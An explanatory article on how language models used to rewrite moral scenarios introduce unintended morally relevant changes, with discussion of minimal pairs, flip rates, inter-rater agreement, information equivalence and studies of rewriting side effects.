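# Unintended morally relevant changes when language models rewrite moral scenarios

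## What is a paired moral case, and what counts as an unintended change?

Many people ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for moral advice, and researchers have tested whether the advice is consistent. A common method is to show a model a short moral story and ask who was in the wrong, then show it a second version with one detail changed and ask again. If the change was trivial but the verdict is different, the model looks unreliable.

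Writing second versions by hand is slow, so researchers with thousands of stories often have another language model write them. That model may change more than they asked for. It might drop the sentence in which someone agreed to a risk, or make a character sound colder. A different verdict on the second version may then be a correct response to the unrequested change. Few researchers have counted how often this happens, and most of the counts cover models that have since been replaced.

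The *base case* is the original moral scenario, and a *variant* is a rewritten version of it. The *rewriter* is the language model that writes the variant, and the *judged model* is the one whose verdicts the researcher is testing. A base case and a variant form a *minimal pair* if the researcher means them to differ in only one feature, the *target feature*. Any other difference between the two texts is an *off-target change*. Many off-target changes are harmless, but one that could reasonably alter the moral verdict is called *drift*.

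### Invariance tests and directional tests

Researchers compare two versions of a scenario because moral questions rarely have an established answer against which to check a single verdict. Nobody can look up, for example, whether a man was wrong to skip his sister's wedding. But a researcher can often say how the verdicts on two versions should relate to each other without knowing what either verdict should be.

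The idea comes from metamorphic testing in software engineering. When programmers cannot specify a program's correct output, they check how the output changes when they alter the input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted this method to language software with a toolkit called CheckList, which includes two relevant types of test. In an *invariance test*, the researcher changes something irrelevant and expects the output to stay the same. Swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline should not change whether a program classifies the tweet as positive or negative. In a *directional test*, the researcher changes something relevant and expects the output to move in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite direction. Adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the program rate it as more positive. Google's commercial classifier failed the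 city test on 20.8% of examples and a test with added negative phrases on 34.6%. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's alterations to large language models.

Moral scenarios can be tested in much the same way. Moving a quarrel from the kitchen to the garden gives an invariance test, since the moral judgment should stay the same. Turning an honest mistake into a deliberate lie gives a directional test, in which blame should increase.

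Both kinds of test assume that the researcher knows what changed. When a program swaps one city name for another from a list, that assumption carries almost no risk. But when a language model rewrites a scenario, it returns a whole new text, and the researcher has only the instruction to rely on. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked a model to change one trivial detail, such as the weather or the time of day, and forbade it to change relationships, intentions or outcomes. They evidently saw the risk, but the prohibition alone doesn't establish that the model complied.

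### The nurse and the experimental drug

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a judged model cares about outcomes, and starts from this invented base case:

> On Tuesday morning a nurse gives a patient an experimental drug. The patient has read about the risks and agreed to take it. The patient recovers.

The researcher tells the rewriter to change the outcome to death and nothing else. It returns this:

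> On Thursday morning a nurse, in a hurry, gives a patient an experimental drug. The patient dies.

| What differs | Base case | Variant | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The patient recovers | The patient dies | Target feature |
| Consent | The patient knew the risks and agreed | No mention | Off-target change, drift |
| Haste | No mention | The nurse is in a hurry | Off-target change, drift |
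| Day | Tuesday | Thursday | Off-target change, not drift |

The day of the week is easy to dismiss as morally irrelevant. The variant also leaves out the patient's consent, which is much harder to dismiss, even though the patient never refuses in the variant. Some readers will assume that a hospital would have obtained a signature, while others will see a nurse experimenting on someone who never agreed. Both readings are reasonable, so the omission counts as drift.

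Haste is a weaker case. Because a patient has died, a reader told that the nurse was rushing will wonder whether anyone checked the dose, even though hurrying is no offense and the variant reports no error. Two careful people could disagree about whether to call this drift, and a definition that depends on what is "reasonable" can't settle the disagreement.

Someone who gave the outcome no weight could still clear the nurse in the base case and condemn the nurse in the variant. If the judged model gives those two verdicts, a researcher who trusts the rewriter will conclude that the model blames the nurse for bad luck.

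### Which features can change a verdict

Intention and knowledge have the best experimental support. In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) separated them with stories that independently varied what a person wanted, what she believed and what happened. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, and she either thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn it or thinks the work is safe. The hand then burns, or the partner happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote eight such stories, each with eight versions. One group of 160 people rated how wrong the behavior was on a seven-point scale, and another group of 160 rated how much blame the person deserved.

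The outcome affected ratings of blame much more than ratings of wrongness. For wrongness, what the person believed would happen explained 62% of the variation in average ratings within a story, what the person desired explained 21%, and what actually happened explained 3%. For blame, the figures were 50%, 13% and 22%. The two ratings differed most for attempted harm, where Jenny wants and expects her partner to be burned but the partner escapes. The escape reduced blame more than wrongness. Purely accidental harm raised blame more than wrongness.

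In the nurse case, a researcher who changes only the outcome should expect human ratings to change very little if the question is "How wrong was it?" and more if it is about blame. A directional test therefore needs a fixed question before researchers can predict the direction of the change, let alone its size.

Other experiments show a similar ordering. *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* reports average ratings of acts, with higher numbers meaning more permissible: 5.86 when nobody intended or suffered harm, 3.48 for accidental harm, 2.32 for attempted harm and 1.29 for harm that someone intended and caused. People rated failed attempts to harm as less permissible than accidents that caused harm. If a rewrite adds a hint that the nurse *expected* the patient to die, that hint could therefore affect the verdict more than the death itself does.

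Cushman also gives an example of why knowledge deserves its own entry. A host who serves a cake believing it is poisoned does wrong even without wanting to hurt the guest. In the nurse's case, the equivalent change would be to add that the nurse had heard of earlier deaths in the trial. How much these mental features matter also depends on the kind of act. Dungan and Young (2019), in *Asking 'why?' enhances theory of mind when evaluating harm*, note that whether someone acted on purpose matters more when people judge harms such as assault than when they judge violations of purity such as incest.

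Consent, by contrast, can change what the act is. The same injection is treatment if the patient agreed to it, but close to assault if a competent patient did not. Consent also shifts responsibility for the risk, so a patient who understood the danger and chose it has a weaker complaint if things go badly.

Outcome is the feature whose moral relevance is most disputed. Cushman opens with two drunk drivers who lose control of their cars on an icy road. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts, while the other hits a young girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether luck should matter this much. An unintended change in outcome counts as drift whichever side is right, because taking outcomes into account is a reasonable position and people who hold it could change their verdict. A bad outcome also changes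 what readers suppose about the agent's mind, a "backwards inference" that Kupfer (2026) describes in *Mental states*.

Relationships determine what people owe each other. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked 423 Americans what different relationships (such as romantic partners, housemates and siblings) are supposed to provide, such as care or reciprocity. Those expectations predicted with high precision how wrong a separate group of 1,320 people found particular actions within each relationship. *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* cites earlier research showing that people think it acceptable for parents to make cruel remarks about a person's weight but treat the same remarks from a colleague as taboo. If a rewriter made the nurse the patient's daughter, a reader would expect more care from her and might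 wonder whether she stood to inherit.

Past conduct changes how a reader explains the present act. *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction* lists a person's prior record among the factors that affect moral judgment, alongside beliefs, desires and consequences. A nurse's lapse that would look like bad luck or fatigue after a clean record looks like negligence if it is the third in a year. Some of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's variants add this kind of information, such as the narrator's admission that "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way".

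Remorse bears on a person's character and can be evidence about their intention, since people seldom regret what they set out to do. This holds even if remorse, because it comes after the act, has no bearing on whether the act was wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked the rewriter to have a narrator insist that their behavior was justified, and to remove anything that contradicted the new stance. In one variant, the rewriter cut "I felt bad for blowing up". The cut arguably followed the instructions, but the pair now differs both in what the narrator claims and in whether the narrator expressed regret.

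### Tone and plausibility

The features so far are facts of the story, or at least claims its narrator makes. Tone is harder to classify. "The nurse gave the patient the drug" and "the nurse went ahead and gave the patient the drug" report the same act, but the second suggests that someone had objected or that the nurse had reason to hesitate. A reader who picks up on that suggestion is judging a slightly different case.

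A change in plausibility has a similar effect. If the variant has the patient die within seconds of taking a mild tablet, readers will look for an explanation, and the obvious ones (a wrong dose, a mix-up, poison) all mean that somebody was at fault. If the story is odd enough, readers may also treat it as a puzzle and answer accordingly.

One workable approach is to write out what the wording implies as a sentence, then ask whether that sentence would count as drift if the variant stated it openly. "Someone had objected" would count. This does not settle every case, because readers differ in which hints they notice, and a language model may respond to hints that a human reviewer misses. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge in their limitations section that even rewrites meant to preserve content can subtly change implied agency, the salience of intent or social distance.

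Some changes of presentation also shift verdicts without giving anyone a reason to change them. *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation* (Leloup, Meert and Samson, 2018) varied only the order in which people learned about an agent's intention and the outcome, and found that participants relied more on whichever came last. Order alone normally supports no new inference about the nurse. A judged model that changes its verdict because the consent sentence moved to the end is being inconsistent, as are people who do the same. The definition needs the word "reasonably" because calling the reordering drift would excuse that inconsistency.

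### Flip rate and noise floor

The usual measure of instability is the *flip rate*, the share of pairs on which the judged model's verdict differs between the two versions. A model that gives different verdicts on 30 of 200 pairs has a flip rate of 15%. Each flip looks like a failure in an invariance test, but a flip in the expected direction is a success in a directional test, so the same flip rate has a different meaning in each.

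Some flips would have happened without any rewrite, because language models usually choose their words with some randomness and may answer differently when they read the identical text twice. How often a model does this is its *noise floor*, and a flip rate means little without it. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave four models each unaltered story three times. GPT-4.1's verdicts varied on 3.9% of stories, and DeepSeek V3's varied on 13.4%.

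Van Nuenen and Sachdeva base their noise floor on how often three readings of the same text fail to be unanimous, but they base their flip rates on how often a variant's verdict differs from the majority of those three. This makes the noise floor somewhat too high a threshold for judging the flip rates. Suppose a model chooses between two verdicts and departs from its usual one at random on 3% of readings. Three readings of the same text will then fail to be unanimous about 8.7% of the time, because there are three chances for a stray answer, while a single new reading will differ from their majority only about 3% of the time.

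### Cohen's kappa

A researcher who wants to know whether a variant contains drift will usually ask people to check, and must then know whether the checkers agree. Counting how often they agree is a poor guide when one answer is much more common than the other. Two reviewers who nearly always answer "no drift" will agree most of the time even if neither has read the texts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

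$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agreed, and $P_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

For example, two reviewers might check the same 100 variants of the nurse story and each flag 10 as containing drift, but both flag only 2 of the same variants. They agree on those 2 and on the 82 that neither flagged, so $P_o$ is 0.84. By chance they would both say "drift" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the variants and both say "no drift" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes $P_e$ 0.82. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. If each reviewer instead flags 50 variants and 42 of these are the same, they again agree on 84 out of 100, but chance agreement falls to 0.50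 and kappa rises to 0.68.

On the scale that McHugh attributes to Cohen, 0.11 is "none to slight" agreement and 0.68 is "substantial". The 0.11 figure reflects how rarely the reviewers agreed on which texts had drifted. Both flagged only 2 of the 18 variants that at least one of them flagged, even though their overall agreement was 84%.

McHugh argues that kappa, in turn, may underestimate agreement because its assumptions about guessing are often unrealistic, and cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples in which agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. McHugh recommends reporting both percent agreement and kappa. For drift, it also helps to report how many variants each reviewer flagged and how many they flagged in common, because when drift is rare, the reviewers' disagreements are confined to those few texts.

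## Can one morally relevant feature be changed without changing another?

A careful person writing the variants instead of a language model would avoid many off-target changes, but not all of them, because some moral features do not vary one at a time. Changing one either changes another or gives readers good reason to think that another has changed. This is not the writer's mistake, but it can still be drift, and a judged model that responds to it may be responding correctly.

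### Surgery without consent

Consent helps determine whether surgery is treatment or assault. If a writer changes one clause so that a competent patient has refused to have her appendix removed, the writer also changes what kind of act the operation is, even though the surgeon makes the same cuts.

Wording also makes it hard to change only one feature. If the base case has the surgeon "operate on" the patient, keeping that phrase makes the variant sound milder than its facts, but replacing it with the loaded phrase "cut her open" adds a second edit.

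Many moral words apply only when certain other facts hold. Taking a neighbor's bicycle is not theft if the neighbor lent it. A liar has to believe that what she says is false, so the directional test that turns an honest mistake into a deliberate lie changes what the speaker knew as well as what she intended. *The Significance of Value Additivity* (Brown, 2020) gives a non-moral example of a feature that can't occur alone, which is that nothing is red without being some particular shade of red. The same seems true of harm. A writer can't add only harm to a story, because it has to be a particular harm, such as a burn, a debt or a humiliation, and each brings its own considerations.

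When two features are linked by meaning, it is sensible to describe the target feature more broadly. If the researcher states that the pair tests both consent and whether the act is treatment or assault, the second change is no longer off-target. But the researcher then can't claim to have measured the effect of consent by itself.

### The chairman and the environment

Changing an outcome looks easier because the same act can have a good or bad result, but Knobe (2003) found a complication in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*. He randomly assigned each of 78 people in a Manhattan park to read one of two short stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will raise profits but harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants profit. The program goes ahead and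 harms the environment. In the other story, the program helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent to that.

Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said that he helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, in which 42 people read about a lieutenant who sends a squad up a hill, the figures were 77% and 30%. Across both experiments, people assigned a lot of blame for the harm (4.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for the benefit (1.4).

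So a researcher could change the side effect, leave the chairman's professed attitude alone, and still find that readers describe his intentions differently. The review *The Knobe Effect* lists replications of this result across different cases, cultures and ages, and divides the explanations into those that appeal to the everyday concept of intentional action and those that do not. If the everyday concept is itself partly moral, this is another link of meaning. But people might also be using the word "intentionally" to express blame, or they might learn more about the chairman from his indifference to a harm than from his indifference to a benefit. Knobe does not treat ordinary usage as settling what is really intentional. Still, it would be odd to say a judged model had malfunctioned if it called the harm intentional and the benefit unintentional, since it would match the majority in both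 of Knobe's groups.

The stories also show that a minimal pair is hard to write by hand, even for a competent experimenter with only a few sentences to control. Knobe describes the chairman stories as identical except that "help" replaces "harm", but the conjunction also changes. The vice-president says "*but* it will also harm the environment" in one and "*and* it will also help the environment" in the other. English more or less requires this, because "but" would sound strange between two pieces of good news. The lieutenant stories differ by much more. The lieutenant's order sends the men into the line of fire in one version and takes them out of it in the other, so the squad has to start out in danger in the second version. These extra changes probably do not explain the results.

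### What a bad outcome suggests

Other features are separate in meaning but tend to occur together, so one is evidence of the other. In the nurse example, the patient's death does not entail that the drug was dangerous, but it makes this more likely.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader thinks the experimental drug is equally likely to be a risky one, which kills 20% of patients, or a safe one, which kills 1%. If the patient recovers, the reader should put the chance that it was the risky drug at 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99), or about 45%. If the patient dies, the chance is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%. Changing only the outcome from recovery to death therefore more than doubles the reader's estimate of the chance that the drug was the risky one.

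Many readers will go further and conclude that the nurse should have foreseen the danger, since a nurse ought to ask about a very dangerous drug. These readers blame the nurse more after a death without giving any weight to luck. A model being evaluated might do the same, and its verdict alone would not show whether it was responding to the death itself or to the risk it inferred from the death.

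Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, report a similar problem in research on international conflict. In one experiment, 705 Americans read about a dispute between China and the United States in the East China Sea, and some of them also read that China had shot down an American military plane. The researchers wanted to test how harm affects people's resolve, but the two groups also formed different beliefs about how hostile China's military intentions were. Another 731 people read a version in which a Chinese plane flew dangerously close to an American one, and the planes either collided or just missed each other. Because chance now decided whether there was harm, the two groups no longer differed in their beliefs about intent.

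### What readers supply for themselves

Readers also form beliefs about things that neither version mentions. Dafoe and colleagues call two versions of a scenario *information equivalent* if the change in the text leaves these background beliefs alone. In symbols, for every reader $i$,

$$B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0)$$

where $Z_i$ is the version that the reader sees and $B_i$ is what the reader then believes about the background. Assigning versions at random does not guarantee this. Randomization makes the two groups of readers alike, but they may still be imagining different cases.

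The main experiment tested this on 3,080 Americans. Each read about a country that would soon have a nuclear bomb. The researchers described the country as either a democracy or not a democracy, then asked about ten of its attributes a decade earlier, such as its wealth, religion and alliances. In the simplest version of the story, which about a third of the respondents read, the label shifted average beliefs about all ten. People who read "democracy" were more likely to imagine a richer country with a white and Christian majority, and an ally and trading partner of the United States. They were also less willing to attack it, but changing the label alone can't separate the effect of democracy from that of the imagined alliance.

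The target feature also changed less than the researchers intended. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2015) estimated in an earlier draft, *Confounding in Survey Experiments*, that a literal reading of the two descriptions should shift beliefs about how democratic the country was by 8 to 11 points on a scale from −10 to 10. In the simplest version, beliefs shifted by 5.5 points. Readers seem to have inferred that a democracy that builds nuclear weapons and refuses every request to stop would not be very democratic.

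Dafoe and colleagues also told some respondents that the situation was general and not about any specific country in the news. This made little difference to the details they filled in. The result suggests that telling a judged model to consider only the stated facts may not solve the problem, although language models may not fill gaps the way people do.

Changing only a name can change the case that readers imagine. When Dafoe and colleagues varied whether a welfare applicant was called Emily or Latoya, readers also formed different beliefs about the applicant's background. Verdicts that follow from such beliefs may still be biased. If a model being tested is harsher on Latoya because it assumes that she has a criminal record, that assumption may be the bias the researcher wants to detect. Dafoe and colleagues write in their draft that the extra beliefs are a problem for someone studying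 the effect of a feature itself, but part of the result for someone studying the effect of *describing* a case in a certain way.

### Stating every linked fact

The obvious remedy is to leave readers nothing to guess. Here is the nurse's story with the patient's death and an attempt to settle the linked questions:

> A nurse gives a patient an experimental drug. The patient has read about the risks and agreed to take it. The nurse knows that the drug kills one patient in 1,000. The nurse is rested, unhurried and properly trained, checks the dose twice and gives the right amount. Nobody has pressed the patient to join the trial, and the nurse gains nothing from it. The patient dies. A later review finds that no test could have predicted the death.

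The base case had 26 words and this version has 83, but a reader may still wonder how ill the patient was or whether a safer treatment existed.

The last sentence is a bigger problem because it has no good counterpart in the version where the patient recovers. Hospitals do not usually review recoveries. If the writer includes a review that finds nobody could have predicted the recovery, the nurse appears to have given a drug that nobody expected to work, which is a worse act. If the writer leaves the review out, the two versions differ by a whole sentence as well as by the outcome.

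Stating one fact can also strengthen an unwanted inference about another. Suppose the writer gives the one-in-1,000 risk but does not mention the dose, and a reader believes that nurses give a wrong dose once in 500 times and that half of these errors are fatal. Fatal errors are then about as common as deaths from the correct dose, so a reader who learns of the death should think it about 50% likely that the nurse made a mistake. If the stated risk had been one in ten, that probability would be about 1%. The writer added the low risk to protect the nurse from suspicion, but it has the opposite effect. Dafoe and colleagues give a similar example. A researcher might set the nuclear scenario in the Middle East to stop readers from guessing the region, but democracy and a Muslim majority are more strongly negatively correlated there than in the world as a whole, so the word "democracy" would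 affect guesses about religion even more.

The experimental evidence for adding details is mixed. When Dafoe and colleagues specified the country's alliances, trade and military strength, the two groups' beliefs moved closer together on those attributes and on closely related ones, but large differences remained on region, wealth, religion, race and oil. The researchers also warn of a "plausibility constraint", meaning that the more details a writer fixes, the less likely any real case is to fit them all. The nurse scenario is already approaching that limit, because such a rested and disinterested nurse treating such a well-informed patient would be unusual in real life.

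Letting chance decide the target feature, as in the story of the two planes, often works better. Dafoe and colleagues did this in the nuclear scenario by having a gunman shoot the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the bullet hits his head and the army takes over, and in the other it hits his shoulder and democracy survives. This reduced most of the unwanted differences in belief, though the results then apply mainly to fragile democracies. In the nurse's case, the writer could make the outcome depend on a rare reaction that no test detects. But the method suits outcomes much better than consent or intention, because a patient whose agreement depends on a coin toss has not really agreed.

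### Kagan's additive fallacy

The philosopher Shelly Kagan argued that even a pair of scenarios that differs in exactly one feature may show little about other cases.

Kagan's best-known target was an argument by James Rachels about euthanasia. In Rachels's example, Smith and Jones each set out to drown a young cousin. Smith drowns his, while Jones finds his already drowning and lets him die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan accepts neither this inference nor its assumption that a morally relevant feature must make a difference in *every* pair of cases that differ only in that feature. *The additive fallacy* (Kagan 1988) traces this assumption to the view that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount and that the act's moral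 status is the total.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives two of his objections. First, somebody could describe another equally well-matched pair in which the killing seems far worse than the letting die. If a single pair could settle the general question, the two pairs together would prove a contradiction. Second, he asks why the features should combine by addition and not by multiplication or in some other way.

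Suppose the nurse's blame equals carelessness multiplied by the badness of the outcome, with a recovery scored 1 and a death scored 3. A nurse with a carelessness score of 0 gets 0 blame either way, so a researcher who tests only this nurse will conclude that outcomes do not matter. A nurse with a carelessness score of 2 gets 2 if the patient recovers and 6 if the patient dies. Both comparisons change only the outcome, but the effect found in one does not predict the effect in the other.

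Brown defends addition, but in a way that does not help Rachels. He discusses a view he attributes to Kant, on which happiness makes things better when it belongs to a virtuous person and worse when it belongs to a vicious one. Brown argues that this view is compatible with adding separate values for virtue and happiness, as long as the sum counts each part only once. The simple sum counts some things twice, because the two propositions overlap in content. Once this is corrected, happiness need not make the same difference to the virtuous and the vicious, so addition no longer supports an inference from one pair of cases to the next. Brown suggests renaming Kagan's error the "Naive Additive Fallacy".

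The best defense of case comparison is to claim less for each pair of cases and use more pairs. If changing only one feature changes the correct verdict, that feature can matter, whether or not the features' effects add up. If the verdict stays the same, the feature made no difference against that background, and the researcher has to try other backgrounds. Cushman's stories did this by combining each belief with each desire and each outcome. With such a design, Kagan's two conflicting pairs become evidence, rather than a contradiction, that some further feature determines when the distinction between killing and letting die matters, and the researcher can look for that feature.

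The same reasoning applies to the models being judged. If a model's judgment of a careful nurse doesn't depend on the outcome, but its judgment of a careless nurse is harsher when the patient dies, the two features may interact in how the model judges. Testing for this requires many versions of each story. The number doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so five features require 32 versions. Some of these will be impossible to write or too strange to believe, because the features are linked by meaning or evidence.

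## Why does a language model asked to change one feature change others too?

Some moral features are linked, so any writer will have trouble changing one without changing another. A language model also makes changes that these links don't require, and this could happen in at least five ways. It rewrites the whole text instead of editing one phrase, and in doing so it may shift the text toward its usual tone, invent reasons for the new fact, interpret a vague instruction in its own way, or drop details to save space.

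Researchers have measured some of these tendencies in experiments on rewriting, but the evidence for others is a handful of examples. None of the experiments counted unintended changes in minimal pairs of moral cases, so they can show that rewriters are prone to a kind of change, but not how often it would spoil a moral test.

### Writing the whole text again

To make the nurse's patient die, a human editor can cross out "recovers" and write "dies". A language model usually produces the whole story again, one word or part of a word at a time. It can copy the original sentences exactly, but each one is another chance to substitute something. Here is an invented variant from a rewriter told to change only the outcome:

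> On Tuesday morning a nurse gives a patient an experimental drug. The patient has heard about the risks from staff and agreed to take it. The patient dies.

In the base case the patient had *read* about the risks. Now the patient's understanding depends on what the staff chose to mention.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how well 19 models preserve a text while editing it. They took real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and fiction, and gave each model an editing task, then a task that reversed it. A perfect model would return the original and score 100. After one round trip, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8, GPT 5.4 scored 94.3 and the older GPT-4o scored 45.6. After ten round trips, their scores had fallen to 80.9, 71.5 and 14.7.

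About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, each of which lowered the score by at least ten points in a single round trip. If rewriters of moral stories fail in the same way, most variants will be nearly faithful and a few will be badly wrong, and an average similarity score would hide this. But the tasks, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense, were much harder than changing a patient's fate. The documents were also far longer than the nurse story, and scores fell with length. After one round trip, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 90.1 on documents of about 10,000.

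This experiment measured copying errors, but it did not show that writing the whole text out again causes them. If rewriting does cause them, models should do better when they can edit only selected passages. Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and all four did slightly worse. However, the models often used the tools to write out whole files, so the comparison is weak evidence about editing selected passages.

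### The rewriter's usual tone

Language models have habits of style, and rewriting gives them an opportunity to apply these habits to somebody else's story. An invented rewrite of the nurse's first sentence might read:

> On Tuesday morning a dedicated nurse administers an experimental drug to a vulnerable patient.

"Dedicated" is evidence about the nurse's character, and "vulnerable" raises doubts about whether the patient could freely agree.

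*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) measured this tendency directly, using 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after reading an expert's comments. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku to compare the models' revisions with the students' own.

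The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Even when asked to make only necessary corrections, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. When asked for general revisions, they also used 37% to 54% more positive words and 24% to 38% more negative ones.

To look for changes in meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a point, with texts of similar content close together. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction. Embeddings also depend on wording, so these distances reflect changes in style as well as meaning.

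The researchers write that the models often changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples rather than a count. One student had concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready". When asked to correct the grammar, claude-haiku wrote that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*. It also removed "perhaps" and added a condition for when the country would be ready. The expert's comments might explain the added condition, but they are unlikely to explain the reversed comparison.

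### Side effects in the steerability study

Tone can also change when the request concerns something else. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,048 requests to rewrite news articles, passages from novels, screen synopses and Reddit posts about embarrassing mistakes. The models included GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and versions of Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Each request specified changes to three of four properties: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Formulas scored every text from 0 to 1 on each property.

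The researchers measured side effects with a quantity they call orthogonality:

$$\text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert(\hat{z} - z_0)_\perp\rVert}{\lVert\hat{z} - z_0\rVert}$$

Here $z_0$ is the original text's set of scores and $\hat{z}$ is the rewrite's. The denominator is the total distance the text moved, and the numerator is the part of that movement at right angles to the requested change. Suppose a user asks for reading difficulty to rise by 0.3 and formality to stay the same. If the rewriter raises difficulty by 0.3 but also raises formality by 0.4, the text has moved 0.5, and orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

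The best model on this measure, Llama 3.3 70B, had a median of 0.718, which means a rewrite moved about as far in other directions as in the requested one. The measure overstates how much the models changed properties the request didn't name. Each request named three properties, and a model that changed those three in the wrong proportions would also score badly.

Chang and colleagues found that when requests mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama 3.3 70B tended to make texts more formal as it made them harder to read. The formulas for measuring the two features do not require this, because difficulty depends on the length of words and sentences, while formality depends on the mix of nouns, verbs, pronouns and other parts of speech. The model also made larger errors when a request went against the usual combination, such as harder to read but less formal (0.535, compared with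 0.404 for requests that fit the combination).

One of the published rewrites suggests that making a text more formal can change morally relevant details. The narrator had written "i know x from high school". Llama 3.1 8B, asked to make the text more formal but easier to read, changed this to "an acquaintance from high school". The original left open whether X was a close friend, and a reader might think the narrator owes a friend more than an acquaintance.

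### Reasons for the new fact

If a rewriter changes one fact, it may add others to make the story hang together. A death seems to call for an explanation, so a rewriter told to change only the outcome might end the nurse story with this invented line:

> The patient dies because the nurse missed an allergy in the notes.

This turns bad luck into negligence. No experiment has measured how often rewriters do it, but *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in film reviews that GPT-4o rewrote from negative to positive. One reviewer had joked that he kept expecting the cast's acting instructors to interrupt the film and apologize. The joke makes no sense in a favorable review, so GPT-4o wrote that the instructors had "crafted such unique performances", a claim that wasn't in the original review.

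In another review, the reviewer said he had given the film a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. GPT-4o changed "worst movie" to "best movie" but kept the score, so he now seems to give a terrible score to the best film he has seen. A rewriter of moral stories must likewise either add a reason for the patient's death or leave something odd unexplained.

### Vague instructions

"Make the nurse more responsible" could mean more conscientious, more in charge or more to blame. The rewriter has to choose, and might produce this invented line:

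> On Tuesday morning a nurse decides, without asking a doctor, to give a patient an experimental drug.

A researcher who only wanted the nurse to be in charge now has a nurse who may have exceeded her authority.

The evidence here is mostly examples. Reber and colleagues point out that asking for a "more helpful" answer is different from asking for a more helpful answer *with additional relevant information*, but they do not measure how much the results differ. Chang and colleagues tested more detailed instructions, such as asking Llama 3.1 8B to use fewer contractions. These tended to make the size of the requested changes more accurate, but large side effects remained.

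Vague words also make side effects harder to measure. When Chang and colleagues asked a language model which of two texts was more formal, its answers matched their formula's only 73% of the time. Some of the errors they recorded may therefore be disagreements about what "formal" means. "Responsible" and "careless" would be even harder to score.

### Lost details

A rewriter that adds a fact but keeps to the original length has to remove something. Suppose the researcher wants the patient to be the nurse's father and asks for a story of the same length. An invented result is:

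> On Tuesday morning a nurse gives an experimental drug to a patient who is her father. The patient has agreed to take it. The patient recovers.

Both versions have 26 words, but this one leaves out that the patient had read about the risks. He still consents, but perhaps without knowing those risks.

Laban and colleagues measured deletion separately from other errors. Weaker models did most of their damage by deleting content, while the strongest models mostly kept the content but got it wrong. Newer models might therefore delete fewer sentences but misstate more of them, which a reviewer could find harder to spot. The essays also contain deletions. For example, in a general revision, gpt-5-mini reduced a student's four objections to self-driving cars to a remark that the technology is "imperfect" and needs development and regulation. Neither study shows that the models made these cuts to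 save space, so that explanation remains a guess.

### Does editing change moral content?

In *Exploring LLMs’ Ability to Spontaneously and Conditionally Modify Moral Expressions*, Greco, La Cava and colleagues (2025) asked 12 fairly small open models to revise, rewrite or continue 20,980 tweets, Reddit posts and news passages, using prompts that did not mention morality. Another model then scored each text from 0 to 1 on five moral dimensions: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation.

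Revising and rewriting had almost no effect on overall moral intensity, with average shifts between −0.03 and 0.05, but they changed which dimensions were most prominent. On average, the models reversed the order of 8% to 22% of the ten possible pairs of the five dimensions when revising, and 12% to 25% when rewriting. A preliminary check with GPT-4o gave similar results.

A text's moral emphasis can change even when its overall intensity barely shifts. If care falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and fairness rises from 0.6 to 0.8, overall intensity stays the same, but a text that was mainly about harm is now mainly about fairness. The ranking measure can register a change too small for readers to notice, for example when two dimensions with scores of 0.02 and 0.03 trade places.

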